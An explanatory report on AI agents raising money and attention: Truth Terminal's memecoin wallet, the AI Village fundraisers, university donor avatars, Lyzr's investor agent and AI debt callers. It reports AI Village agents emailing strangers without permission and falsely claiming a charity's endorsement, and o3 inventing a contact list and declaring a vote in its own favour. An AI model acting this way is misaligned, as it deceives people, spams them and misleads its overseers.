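The followers lose $1,890, and all but 33 cents of it goes to the early buyer. Giving the bot one million of his ten million coins costs him only 33 cents, the extra he would have made by selling all ten million instead of nine million before the followers arrived. At the top of the curve, though, those coins have a paper value of $400. A successful memecoin soon moves to ordinary exchanges, where buyers and sellers set the price, but early holders still depend on later buyers.

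Strangers sent Truth Terminal coins because a mention from the bot could multiply the value of the coins they kept. Even a gift that the bot ignored could be useful, because pump.fun publicly lists each coin's holders, and a promoter could point to the bot's wallet on the list. After GOAT, according to Pirate Wires, scammers and fans made thousands of coins in the bot's honour and constantly tweeted at it in the hope of a mention. One of these coins, Fartcoin, reached a market value of $2.4 billion in January 2025.

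A trader who thought the bot's posts were gibberish could still profit by guessing that other people would buy GOAT after reading them, so buyers did not have to trust the bot the way donors trust a charity. The rise in GOAT's price is good evidence that people paid attention to the bot, but much weaker evidence that anyone felt loyal to it. Price can also be a misleading measure of attention, because a few large holders can push it around. *A Midsummer Meme's Dream* (2025) examined 707 memecoins that had more than doubled in value and found that in 385 of them a few holders owned an alarming share of the supply.

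### What the wallet was worth

Published figures for October 2024 differ widely, mostly because GOAT's price changed daily. *Terminal Of Truths* (2024), by the crypto-wallet tracking company Arkham, reports 1.93 million GOAT in the bot's wallet, worth about $635,000, along with a few smaller gifts.

| Date in 2024 | Market value of GOAT | Value of the bot's wallet | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 October | Over $150 million | About $300,000 in GOAT | Know Your Meme |
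| About 16 October | Over $300 million | About $656,000 | Arkham |
| 18 October | — | Over $1 million | Know Your Meme |
| About 20 October | Over $500 million | — | The Information |
| Later peak | $1.3 billion | — | Pirate Wires |

The first two columns of figures measure very different things. Market value is the latest price multiplied by every coin in existence, including coins whose owners could never sell at that price. The bot's wallet held only about 0.2% of the GOAT supply, according to Arkham. Headline writers who said the bot had made hundreds of millions of dollars confused the value of the coin with the value of the gifts.

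The gifts were also hard to spend. Vasileva (2025), in *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal*, reported that by January 2025 the wallets contained more than 500 kinds of coin with a paper value of $43 million. One donated coin, BORI, accounted for more than half of that value. Vasileva noted that selling such gifts would practically kill the projects behind them. Like the last seller in the invented example, the bot had a large fortune on paper that would shrink as soon as anyone started selling.

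### How much the bot did by itself

Andreessen's firm described Truth Terminal as an autonomous chatbot that produced its posts independently. Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* more cautiously called the bot's endorsement of GOAT an "apparently independent choice". Ayrey himself described the bot as less independent than either account did.

In mid-July 2024, soon after the grant, Ayrey wrote that "there's no unsupervised posting yet". After GOAT took off, he told Agnew that he chose among branches of the model's output, picked out the salient parts and generated more text from there. Agnew introduced him as the "human operator". In a statement that October, reported in ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*, Ayrey acknowledged that he also managed the bot's wallet, but maintained that the bot had written all its tweets itself.

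These statements are compatible, because Ayrey could leave every word to the model and still greatly influence what the public read by choosing which posts to publish. Suppose that a model recommends a certain coin in one of every twenty replies it drafts. An operator who reads one draft will probably see no recommendation, but one who reads twenty has a 64% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰), and he can truthfully publish it as the model's own words. This also explains how Ayrey could later describe the project as a study in the risks of "unsupervised infinite idea generation", since the model generated ideas without supervision even though Ayrey, in New Zealand, decided which ones to post.

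The Information reports that Ayrey did not prompt the bot to promote GOAT, which is plausible because the bot had already received a stranger's message about the coin. But if Ayrey was still approving posts in October, as his interview suggests, he could have stopped the endorsement but did not.

Outsiders can't verify how much of Truth Terminal's activity was its own. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* points out that Ayrey held both the bot's X account and the private key to its wallet. He could post as the bot or delete its posts, and nobody would be able to tell. The piece was written by the builders of TEE HEE, a rival bot whose account they sealed inside secure hardware, so it promotes their own solution. It doesn't accuse Ayrey of cheating, and its argument doesn't depend on anyone having cheated, because an operator who promises to leave an account alone still has access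 to it.

The Daily Dot was sceptical for a different reason. It accepted that the wallet was real and held nearly half a million dollars, but stressed that the money came from memecoin traders' donations and so didn't make the bot a self-made millionaire. Some people interested in AI safety saw the same events as an early example of a model charming humans into handing over resources. Ayrey gave this view some support when he told Agnew that the model had persuaded him to act on its behalf through "the sheer force of its humor and stickiness". The model did post requests for money, with plans that included a data centre and some forests. But the events can be explained without assuming that it was pursuing money, since traders had their own reasons to send coins, as Ayrey did to keep the experiment going.

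The bot was also easy to manipulate. Arkham traces its wallet on Solana, the blockchain that GOAT runs on, to a user who prompted it to create one, which humans then had to set up. According to Pirate Wires, it once posted about a coin because someone had threatened to throw it into a bathtub with a microwave. Someone without the bot's password could therefore reach its followers by sending a message that the model would answer in a useful way, if Ayrey let the answer through. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding* compared the whole thing to an augmented reality game for crypto gamblers. Ayrey eventually built a filter to reduce the bot's dealings with them.

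Truth Terminal is an awkward case for judging whether an agent could use its standing for ends its principals had not set, because Ayrey had set hardly any. The endorsement served the anonymous developer and the early buyers at least as well as it served the bot, and a human who could have refused let it through. The case does show that many people will act on an agent's post when they expect to profit, even if they know little about who approved it.

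### The hijacking of Ayrey's account

In October 2024, at the height of the excitement, someone hijacked Ayrey's own X account. Pirate Wires describes the culprit as a man in Australia who was "rugging" people and losing the proceeds in online casinos. Rugging means promoting a coin, selling one's own holding once buyers have pushed up the price, and leaving them with a nearly worthless coin. The thief corresponds to the early buyer in the invented example, but used a hijacked account instead of a gift to the bot.

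Traders watched Ayrey for news of Truth Terminal, so a post under his name could also move a price. The thief therefore didn't need the bot's account or the key to its wallet. At Amway, customers' feelings about the seller partly shaped their feelings about the company. Something similar seems to have happened in reverse here, with the bot's fame making its operator a target for theft. An organisation that puts a popular agent online has to protect the accounts of the staff known to run it, as well as the agent's own.

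A long dispute over who owns an account is also very different from a theft that lasts an hour. Gutman and JLM fought for years over accounts that were valuable for steady work with brides. A memecoin thief needs control only long enough to post and sell. X can return a stolen account to its owner, but nobody can reverse a completed crypto payment, and a court ruling three years later would do little for the buyers.

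An X account is also harder to secure than a wallet. Anyone with a wallet's private key can spend the coins, so protecting the money mostly means protecting that key. Nous Research lists several ways into an X account: a password reset by email or phone, an app the owner once connected, or a device that is still logged in. Ayrey could have kept the bot's coins safe and still lost control of the account that gave them their value.

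### A foundation to hold the money

By the time of his October statement, Ayrey had a conflict of interest. He held 1.25 million GOAT that other people had given him, worth about $410,000 at the price in Arkham's report, and he could influence what the bot posted about the coin. He said he had stopped trading it because he knew too much about how the project worked. He also promised to transfer the bot's wallet to a trust or similar entity, and to leave its holdings alone until a transparent system of governance was in place.

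In January 2025 Ayrey announced a non-profit, the Truth Collective. It would hold all the wallets and intellectual property connected with the bot, according to CoinGape's *GOAT Price Pumps 16% As Truth Terminal Dumps FARTCOIN For Goatseus Maximus* (2025). A council of "highly ethical humans" would serve as the bot's agents and advocates, and as training data. The non-profit could hire staff, make grants and buy computer chips. It also had a practical motive, since lawyers were looking for a way to assign the coins to the bot without leaving Ayrey with a tax bill based on the coins' paper value.

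Pandey reports in *Truth Terminal Foundation Brings Independent AI to Crypto* that Ayrey's goal for 2025 was to make the bot a "sovereign, independent entity". Truth Terminal would one day own itself, which would require a change in the law almost everywhere. Until then, Ayrey described the arrangement as a kind of guardianship or conservatorship, in which someone manages the affairs of a person who can't manage their own. Pirate Wires adds that the foundation lets the bot enter into contracts through human custodians. Neither CoinGape nor Vasileva gives the foundation's legal form or the country where Ayrey registered it, and both matter. For example, a beneficiary can usually take a trustee to court, but it is hard to see who could bring such a case for a chatbot.

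The comparison with guardianship is also weak because a guardian is supposed to find out what the ward wants, whereas Ayrey's company, Upward Spiral, trains the model whose wishes the foundation is meant to respect. By 2025 the bot was repeatedly offering to give Ayrey all its memecoin money, and he hoped that it would one day choose to invest in his work and sit on his board. Such offers are poor evidence of an independent wish, because Ayrey would receive the money and also chooses the training material. Council members with no stake in the company could refuse them, provided that Ayrey can't replace those members.

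On 21 January 2025, almost immediately after the new arrangements began, the foundation sold a large part of its Fartcoin privately to an anonymous buyer. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* reports that Ayrey had discussed the sale with a financial committee, and that the buyer agreed not to resell in a way that would affect the market. Vasileva put the amount at 15 million coins. Jacob (2025), in *FARTCOIN Crashes After $25M Sell-Off, Trust in Terminal of Truths Shaken*, valued the sale at $25 million.

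Despite the precautions, Fartcoin fell by more than 16% in a day, while GOAT, which the foundation had bought with part of the proceeds, rose by about as much. Ayrey still owned GOAT, so the purchase probably increased his own wealth too, although he had said he would donate his coins to the bot when it became practical. Jacob reports that the sale made some holders doubt how authentic the AI was. People who had enjoyed the idea of a bot with its own fortune learned that a committee of humans could sell it, and at least some of them cared. That reaction is the closest thing in this case to a measurement of attachment.

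### Where the bot, the following and the money stand

The evidence for late 2026 is thin. The Grid's *Truth Terminal*, an undated entry in a registry of crypto projects, lists the bot as active and "semi-autonomous" and a new framework for running it, called Loria, as still in development. The account's following stayed close to 250,000 through October 2025, even after the excitement over GOAT faded. Follower counts overstate interest, however, because people who lose interest rarely unfollow.

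The $43 million was the paper value in January 2025 of coins whose prices could halve in a week, so it can't be used to estimate what the treasury is worth now. Anyone who knows the current wallet addresses can look up what the wallets hold, but estimating what a sale would raise is much harder.

Control of Truth Terminal has changed less than the talk of sovereignty suggests. The January plan moved the wallets from Ayrey to a foundation he set up, and humans still hold the keys. Ayrey has also been modifying the bot's framework since November 2024, and his company has been training it to behave more gently, while its name and account have stayed the same. Followers have had no reliable way to tell whether a change in its manner came from a new version of the model or from the person choosing its posts.

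## The AI Village charity fundraisers of 2025 and 2026

People who gave to the AI Village's fundraisers got nothing back, whereas many of the strangers who sent coins to Truth Terminal hoped to profit from its posts, so the fundraisers are better evidence of whether AI agents can win people over. The AI Village is an experiment in which several language models, each with its own computer, pursue a shared goal while anyone can watch online. AI Digest, a project of the American non-profit Sage, runs it. The agents raised $1,984 for two charities in spring 2025, and much more capable models raised $510 a year later.

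### How the village works

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had suggested giving 100 agents a computer each and streaming what they did, and AI Digest started with four. The agents ran for about two hours a day and shared a chat room with human visitors, according to Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap*, the organisers' account of the first fundraiser.

Each agent works in a loop. It receives a prompt containing its instructions, its notes and recent events, and it chooses one action, such as clicking a button or sending a chat message. The village's server carries out the action and sends back a new screenshot. After about 40 actions, the agent writes down what it wants to remember and starts again with only its notes. According to the FAQ that AI Village published in June 2026, an agent may drop its X account from its notes and never post again.

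The organisers control most of what the agents use. They give each agent a Google account with a mailbox, which it can use to sign up for other sites, and they can pause or remove any agent. The agents do not hold the donations, which go through fundraising platforms to the charities.

### $1,984 in 2025

The first four agents were Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. Asked to choose a charity, they picked Helen Keller International, which gives vitamin A supplements to children, and later added the Malaria Consortium for European donors. AI Digest's *Collaboratively choose a charity and raise as much money as you can* reports that the campaign ran for 66 hours over 38 days. A Claude model wrote that summary and most of AI Digest's other histories of the village. AI Digest warns that these histories may contain mistakes.

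Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the useful work. It set up the first donation page on JustGiving, opened an account on X, answered questions from the public, sent out a press release and posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing good efficiently. The best-received posts were parodies about mosquito executives panicking over donations to fight malaria. The other agents wrote many planning documents that nobody used, and visitors easily distracted them with cat videos and word games.

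The agents published a final appeal, *Last Chance to Make a Difference!*, on 9 May. By then they had raised $1,481 from 17 supporters for Helen Keller International and $503 from nine for the Malaria Consortium, against a goal of $3,500 for each. The campaign closed with the same total, so the appeal apparently raised no money.

### Complaints about later outreach

Over the following months the organisers set other goals that depended on persuading people, and the agents began to annoy strangers. In autumn 2025 the agents built a website that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and then a daily puzzle game. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that the Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. The agents had invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

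Most of the emails contained false claims. The agents had no reputation with these charities, so they used that of the development charity Heifer International without permission. Heifer had turned down the benefits checker, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that the refusal counted as "social proof". The agents exaggerated more with each email, until Claude Opus 4.1 wrote that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it around the world.

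That December the organisers asked the agents to perform random acts of kindness and to count only those the recipient confirmed were welcome, but the agents sent hundreds of thank-you emails to programmers and teachers. According to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), Claude Haiku 4.5 had counted 157 acts by Christmas Day. Guido van Rossum, who created the programming language Python, replied "Stop." The web developer Dan Abramov told the agents that spamming people was not a kindness.

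Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go, was so angry about the email that he posted a string of obscenities, and Gizmodo, a technology news site, covered the story. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, used the village's public logs to work out that Claude Opus 4.5 had found Pike's address in the record of a code change he had made. Willison objected less to the agents' mistakes than to the organisers' decision to let them email strangers with no human review. He also noticed that some people were furious with Anthropic, which had nothing to do with the experiment, because the email was signed "Claude Opus 4.5". An agent that uses its model's name can therefore damage the reputation of the model's developer, even when the developer has no control over the agent.

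On 26 December Adam Binksmith, who co-created the village, told the agents to stop sending unsolicited emails. He admitted that he should probably have done so during the autumn campaign. In April 2026 the organisers added a tool for agents to request permission to contact people or post on sites meant for humans. The organisers approve a request only if the message would be of substantial value to the recipient, which is a hard test for an appeal for money to meet. Agents don't need permission to reply to anyone who has written to them first or to contact AI agents outside the village.

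### $510 in 2026

The second fundraiser, in April 2026, marked the village's first anniversary and supported Doctors Without Borders. The main team was Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, joined near the end. In *How 12 AI Agents Collaborated to Raise $205 for Doctors Without Borders*, the Gemini agent, gemini-3-1-pro, credited a team of twelve. But AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase* describes several of the village's other agents playing a role-playing game in a separate chat room later in the campaign.

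The team produced far more than the agents of 2025 had. It made a 29-page website, two videos, a trivia quiz, a memory game about medical supplies and a poem that would appear once donations reached $500. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Claude Sonnet 4.6 introduced itself as an AI agent and asked for donations.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | $1,984 | $510 |
| Donors | 26 (17 and 9, counting anyone who gave to both charities twice) | 17 |
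| Average per donor | $76 | $30 |
| Running time | 66 hours | Similar, by design |
| Could visitors write in the chat? | Yes | No |
| Unsolicited contact with humans | No general ban | Only with approval |

By June 2026, running the village cost around $10,000 a month, far more than the $510 raised, but raising money was not the purpose.

### Why donors gave less

The organisers attribute the smaller 2026 total to a loss of interest. Tekofsky (2026) reports in *More capable AI, less money raised* that most of the 2025 donations came from people watching the agents, and that the audience was less excited the second time. The organisers had closed the chat to humans in summer 2025 because newer models could manage without help, so visitors could no longer advise or tease the agents. By 2026 many people were also using AI agents at work, so a fundraiser run by agents was less of a novelty.

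A smaller audience would explain why there were a third fewer donors, but not why the average gift fell by more than half, which accounted for slightly more of the drop in the total. If the 17 donors of 2026 had given the 2025 average of $76 each, the agents would have raised about $1,300. Gifts may have been smaller because the chat was closed to visitors. In 2025, several agents typed an email's subject into the recipient field, and a visitor who had spent an afternoon correcting them probably felt some stake in their fundraiser. With so few donors, though, two or three generous people could account for the whole difference in the average gift.

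Agents could still attract people after the chat closed. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 gained 98 subscribers to its Substack newsletter in one week. Tekofsky adds in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that the audience and customers for these later projects were often viewers of the village. The closed chat is unlikely to be the whole explanation, and fading novelty probably mattered too.

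The rule on outreach is another possible cause. Partway through the campaign, *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village* (gemini-3-1-pro, 2026) reported that the agents had asked to post on several sites and were still waiting for an answer. A bug had already lost every request from the day the organisers introduced the request tool. Such delays are harmful in a short campaign. But there is little reason to think that more cold emails would have helped, since the benefits checker's email campaign had produced replies from only one charity, all refusals. Restrictions on public posts may have done more harm than those on email, because potential donors read Reddit and the Effective Altruism Forum.

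The rule may also have led the agents to aim most of their 2026 promotion at other AI agents, which had no money but could be contacted without permission. Tekofsky points out that they had just spent a week talking to agents outside the village and simply carried on. This promotion could still reach donors, because agents have people behind them, but two donors was a poor result for weeks of posting. One donation came from another copy of Claude Opus 4.6 together with "his principal Evan", after an earlier exchange with the village. The other donor was the person who had verified Gemini's account on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

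In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich, who followed the village as an outside observer, puts some of the blame on the agents' priorities. The agents worked harder at proving that it was safe to give than at finding people who might want to. They worried that people wouldn't trust a fundraiser run by AI, and adopted the motto "Verify the rails, not the custodians", meaning that donors should check the payment link and the public receipts instead of relying on the agents' good character. This is good advice, because a donor who pays the charity through an established platform hardly needs to trust the agent, unlike Coleman's diamond merchants, who had to trust each other.

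The choice of charity could also have mattered. GiveWell, an organisation that looks for the most cost-effective charities, recommended both programmes the agents supported in 2025. Sage has loose ties to the effective altruism movement, whose members take GiveWell's advice seriously, so some viewers may have been less keen on Doctors Without Borders.

One campaign in each year is too few to separate these causes. The organisers' account is the most plausible, because it fits what donors wrote. The main donation page, *AI Village Turns 1* (Claude Opus 46 Model, 2026), carries five messages from donors. All five address the agents or praise what they were doing ("You guys are precious!!"), while only two mention the merits of the charity. None singles out a particular model for praise, so these donors seem to have been attached to the group and the experiment.

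### What each agent built up

Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained hundreds of followers on X in 2025 and raised most of that year's money. How much the followers contributed is unclear, since many of them were probably watching the village anyway. On the last day of the campaign, when a final appeal to followers would have been most useful, suspensions and access problems left the agents unable to use either of their X accounts.

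o1 tried to build a reputation before asking for anything. Reddit users award each other points, called karma, for comments they like, and some of its forums accept posts only from people who have earned enough. o1 planned to collect karma by commenting, then post about the fundraiser. A human newcomer might do the same. But Reddit suspended the account for being a bot before o1 could post, so its karma never brought in a donor. Platform rules on bots can wipe out an agent's standing in this way however well other users think of it.

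GPT-5.4 had only about ten followers on X in 2026. Tekofsky jokes that GPT models are bad at social media and Claude Sonnet models are good at it, but a later result suggests the platform matters at least as much. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to maximise its followers on X from July to November 2026 and went from 190 to 254, according to AI Digest's *Claude Sonnet 4.5*. It wrote dozens of replies a day, but X was probably hiding some of its posts.

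Claude Opus joined ClawPrint, a small blogging site for AI agents. The site had 37 writers and 3,366 posts, and Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of its 187,460 comments, or about 56 per post. Bourdieu thought a network needs constant effort, which Claude Opus certainly supplied, but hardly anyone answered, and the comments had no visible value for the fundraiser.

A human supporter called Minuteandone was a more valuable contact. Minuteandone told GPT-5.4 that it could open a YouTube channel, which GPT-5.4 had assumed was impossible, and suggested that the agents build a game. Minuteandone also reported broken links and complained that the campaign's automatic thank-you letters felt like lying because they didn't come from the agents. The agents usually fixed such problems within minutes.

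One agent, o3, also gained influence inside the village in 2025 and used it badly. It had replaced o1, and it repeatedly put itself in charge of shared projects. While the agents were organising a public event, o3 convinced the others that it had a list of 93 contacts, and they wasted more than eight hours on the nonexistent list. When visitors called for a vote on its leadership, o3 announced a result in its own favour without checking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet counted the votes and found that nine of the 13 were against it. o3 stepped down but kept claiming a central role in later projects, and the organisers eventually removed it from the village. Outside the village, no agent had enough standing to do comparable harm. An agent that wanted the donations for another cause would have had to persuade people to use a different link while the organisers and the public were watching.

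### What the next model inherited

The organisers replaced three of the four original agents during the 2025 campaign. On 15 April they replaced GPT-4o, which kept pausing itself, with GPT-4.1, and the next day they replaced o1 with o3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned down a visitor's offer of an upgrade and promised to do better, but the organisers replaced it with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 24 April.

Donors don't seem to have minded the replacements. In its last notes, which AI Digest kept online, o1 mentioned GPT-4.1 as a colleague and gave the total raised as $400. If that figure was up to date, about four-fifths of the money arrived after the first two replacements. But this is weak evidence about whether donors were attached to particular models, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent they were most likely to know, stayed throughout.

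The replacements had to learn the job from scratch and inherited little social capital. o1's Reddit account was already suspended, so o3 made images for the campaign instead. There was no donor list either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet once decided to email donors to thank them because it had read that this encourages people to give again. It wrote the message and then made up an address to send it to, and a human had to explain why it wouldn't arrive.

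Claude 3.7 Sonnet left the village on 19 February 2026, according to AI Digest's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet*, about six weeks before the second fundraiser. The organisers keep the memories of retired agents and can bring them back, but GPT-5.4 had ten followers on X, which shows that it had not taken over the old audience there. The new team also had no addresses for the 26 earlier donors, so it couldn't write to the people who were perhaps most likely to give.

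The new agents didn't know how much their predecessors had raised. They saw $232 on one of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's pages, mistook it for the 2025 total and celebrated beating it, until Binksmith corrected them in mid-April. The agents had a tool to search the village's public history, which contained the true figure. Kozobarich found that the agents habitually write long handover notes and histories but seldom go back to them.

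## AI donor officers, sales callers and debt collectors that speak for an institution

The AI Village's second team of fundraisers had no addresses for the people who had given the year before. By contrast, William & Mary, a university in Virginia, has hundreds of thousands of prospective donors but too few staff to write to them, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *The A.I. That's Already Raising Money*. Since 2024, universities, hospitals and charities have used AI agents to write to prospective donors in the institution's name. Companies have also used agents to approach investors on their behalf and, for longer, to chase late payments. These agents start with an institution's contacts and reputation, so their actions can help or harm it.

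### Givzey's donor officers

Givzey, a Boston company founded by the former fundraiser Adam Martel, sells an AI fundraiser that it calls a virtual engagement officer. Its research lab, Version2.ai, began with a group of 13 American universities. Each customer gives its officer a name and a computer-generated face. William & Mary named its officer Wren, Bucknell University chose Lauren, and the Illinois Institute of Technology chose Scarlet.

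The customer assigns the avatar a list of about 1,000 people. The avatar exchanges texts and emails with them, sends them recorded videos, and can order notes handwritten by a robot. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can AI Raise Money and Not Replace Humans* (2025) describes how much the avatar decides for itself. When William & Mary received the highest classification for research universities, its avatar, Wren, started telling donors and answered those who asked what the classification meant. Wren sent an alumnus interested in entrepreneurship a three-year-old university video that staff had forgotten. It also sends birthday greetings.

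The avatar uses only material the institution has approved, and it doesn't search the web. Human supervisors can tell it to promote an event or mention a study trip to donors who like biology. At Illinois Tech, Susan Lewers receives a weekly report from Scarlet, and she added her own email address and phone number to its list to get the same messages as donors. She doesn't approve messages beforehand, because she wouldn't ask to read her human officers' emails either.

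At the end of one year, Scarlet made a video and texted it to everyone on its list before Lewers had seen it. Lewers panicked briefly, then found that the video contained only approved material. Illinois Tech at one point put Scarlet's list at 709 people, so a bad message could have reached about 700 prospective donors before anyone at the university read it. Approved material limits what an avatar can say in pursuit of goals its institution hasn't set, but nobody has to approve each message before the avatar sends it.

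Institutions that use AI donor officers tell donors that the officer is an AI. Bucknell's director of annual giving introduced Lauren in an email that explained the role, according to Version2's *The Future of Fundraising*. Cleveland State University announced its avatar in an article titled *Meet Ava, CSU's First Fully Autonomous AI Advancement Team Member* (2025). Illinois Tech lists Scarlet on the web page where donors can meet the fundraising team. A donor who missed the announcement might still assume that a person wrote the officer's handwritten birthday note.

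### Who has the records and the donors' loyalty

The avatar has the same access to the institution's donor database as a human fundraiser, according to NonProfit PRO's *Givzey Autonomous Frontline Fundraiser Gains Memory With Blackbaud Integration*. Version2 added this access after donors in early tests kept asking how much they had given over the years. Because the names, addresses and gift records are in the university's own database, the university would keep them if the avatar stopped working.

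But correspondence creates new records. Over two years, Wren might learn that one alumnus has just retired and that another answers only texts about rowing. If those messages were stored only on the vendor's computers, a university that changed vendors would keep every address but lose the details that made Wren's messages personal, unless its contract entitled it to the message history.

The little evidence available suggests that donors are attached more to the institution than to Wren. Some donors wish Wren happy holidays in return, which may show affection or only politeness. Martel reports that many donors say they have not heard from their college in 15 or 20 years. He doubts this is literally true and thinks they mean that nobody there had taken a personal interest in them. Their complaint is about the college, so they probably had a tie to it long before Wren existed. People aged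 50 to 70 respond most, which surprised Givzey but makes sense if the avatar mainly revives old ties.

The universities also pass promising donors on to human staff. Scarlet's job is to build prospects' interest before the officers who handle major gifts take over, and William & Mary wants Wren to do the same. This limits how loyal donors can become to the avatar, much as a firm protects itself by making sure customers know more than one of its staff.

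### How much of the money is extra

The published totals come from Givzey:

| Date | Total raised | Scale at the time |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $100 | First gift, to the College of Charleston |
| May 2025 | $1 million | 35,000 donors |
| July 2025 | $2 million | 50 institutions |
| March 2026 | $10 million | — |
| About August 2026 | $20 million | 200 partners |

Most of the gifts are small. The NonProfit Times' *Autonomous AI Fundraisers Already Raising Millions* reports more than 25,000 gifts worth over $4 million in a year, an average of about $160. Givzey (2026) announced a $100,000 gift to La Salle University and presented it as a sign that avatars can work with major donors. La Salle's fundraiser said nobody there had expected it.

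The size of these totals matters less than what they count. Givzey (2025) described the first million as money raised from donors in the avatar's portfolio. Some of those donors had given in previous years and would have given again without the avatar. Such a total rises whenever customers assign more donors to avatars, even if the avatars persuade nobody.

Two early customers show how hard it is to tell whether an avatar persuaded donors to give. Bucknell's avatar raised over $250,000 when Givzey had expected $60,000 at most, and Martel's explanation is that Bucknell "really put great donors in the portfolio". Bucknell accounts for about an eighth of the $2 million raised at 50 institutions. William & Mary started with people who had never given or seemed unlikely to give much. Matthew Lambert, who runs its fundraising, now thinks this was too cautious and recommends giving the avatar better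 donors. That would raise the total, but money from regular donors is weaker evidence of persuasion than money from people who had never given.

In the 2026 results, about 43% of the donors whom avatars engaged gave more than the year before, and the increased gifts were 66% larger on average, according to Pulse 2.0's *Givzey*. In any large group of donors, some will increase their gifts with or without an avatar, and these figures leave out everyone who gave less. Suppose that 100 donors gave $100 each last year. If 43 of them now give $166 each, they give $7,138 in total. The whole group's giving would then be about the same as last year's $10,000 even if half of the other 57 stopped giving and the rest gave $100 again.

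A university could settle the question with a lottery. William & Mary had more than 30,000 donors in a year and managed meaningful contact with only 10,000. It could take 2,000 of the rest, give a random half to Wren, and send the other half the usual appeals. Then:

extra money = gifts from Wren's 1,000 donors − gifts from the other 1,000

If Wren's half of the donors gave $40,000 (the average per institution in July 2025) and the other half gave $28,000, Wren would have raised an extra $12,000. Givzey says the average customer's annual return is about four times. If that means gifts worth four times the fee, the fee in this invented example would be $10,000 and the university would gain $2,000. A customer would break even if a quarter of the gifts were extra. That seems achievable with neglected donors but less certain with Bucknell's.

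Participation and donations also rose at Cleveland State after it launched Ava in May 2025 (Karabin, 2026, *Cleveland State University utilizing AI to boost alumni/donor involvement*). This is some evidence that Ava helped, but a new campaign or a good year for the stock market would produce the same pattern.

Givzey also reports that only 0.1% of donors opt out. But people who delete an email unread don't opt out, so the low rate is better evidence that avatars rarely offend donors than that donors like them.

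### Lyzr's fundraising agent

Lyzr, a start-up that sells software for building AI agents, has twice used its own product to deal with investors. In 2025 a program called Agent Sam answered routine questions during an $8 million funding round. Co-founder Anirudh Narayan told Indian Startup News, in *No pitch decks, no investor calls*, that this cut a month's work to two weeks. He also called it a great marketing channel, and said Sam had started conversations but had not closed any.

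For its next round, of $100 million, Lyzr built a successor agent called SivaClaw. According to the company's LinkedIn announcement, quoted in Pulse 2.0's *Lyzr AI Raises $100 Million Series B*, SivaClaw dealt with more than 130 investors and drafted the investment memos, and investors expressed interest in putting in $400 million. Lyzr said that the agent starts the conversation and people finish it.

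*AI Is No Longer Just Building Companies* (Fry, 2026) reports that SivaClaw recorded which slides of the pitch each investor spent longest on, so the founders could see what interested or confused people. It also helped the founders choose among investors once investors had offered too much money. The founders themselves told the company's story, built the relationships and negotiated the terms.

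Reports differ on whether the round had closed. *Lyzr used its own AI agent to help raise a $100mn round* (Dina, 2026) described it as on track on 9 July 2026, while Pulse 2.0 and Fry treat the money as raised. Either way, the $400 million was interest, which investors can withdraw freely until they sign.

The agent's contribution to that interest is even harder to isolate than Wren's to alumni giving. Investors were eager to back makers of AI agents in 2026. The round would value Lyzr at $500 million, twice its value in March, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI agent startup Lyzr reportedly raising $100M at $500M valuation* (2026). The fundraising also advertised the product, and some investors may have written in to see how the agent would reply. Speed is the most believable benefit, and co-founder Siva Surendira said that SivaClaw had simply sped up the process.

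Lyzr replaced one persona with another between the two rounds, and its second target was more than twelve times its first. Investors were evidently not attached enough to Agent Sam for the company to need to keep it. Dina's article even uses the old name for the 2026 agent. The new name comes from Surendira, so any reputation it carries derives from a founder whom investors can meet.

According to Forkast, Jeff Barnes, who runs a network of investors, argues that investors are supposed to check a company independently and should not use its own AI as their main source of facts when deciding whether to send it $100 million. Founders have always had a conflict of interest when supplying facts about their own companies, but an agent that answers 130 investors at once can repeat the same error to all of them, and an investor who questions the founder in person can see her hesitate. Through the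 agent, Lyzr also now has a record of what more than 130 investors asked and which slides they lingered on, which will be useful the next time it needs money.

### Two experiments with debt collectors

Borrowers who are behind on a loan have less reason to welcome a call than investors, who hope for a profit, or alumni, who often have some affection for their college. The best evidence on what happens when an institution uses a machine to talk to people comes from *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which covers more than 22 million late-payment cases at a large online lender in China.

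The lender first used AI callers in 2018, and the versions in the study date from 2021 and 2022. They were much more limited than today's language models. The software told the borrower what was overdue, asked for payment within two hours, sorted the reply into one of seven categories and gave a suitable answer. If the borrower asked for more time, it offered until the end of the day. Its voice was easy to recognise as synthetic.

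Choi and colleagues measured success by how much of the overdue amount the lender had recovered by a given day, counting later payments for slightly less:

Y = (1 / D) × Σₜ Pₜ / (1 + 0.24/365)^(t − 2)

D is the amount overdue on day 2, when calls began, and Pₜ is what the borrower paid on day t. The 0.24 is an annual interest rate of 24%, roughly what the lender charged. If Y is 0.50, the lender has recovered half of what was due. A nine-point gap between two groups means a difference of nine yuan for every hundred overdue.

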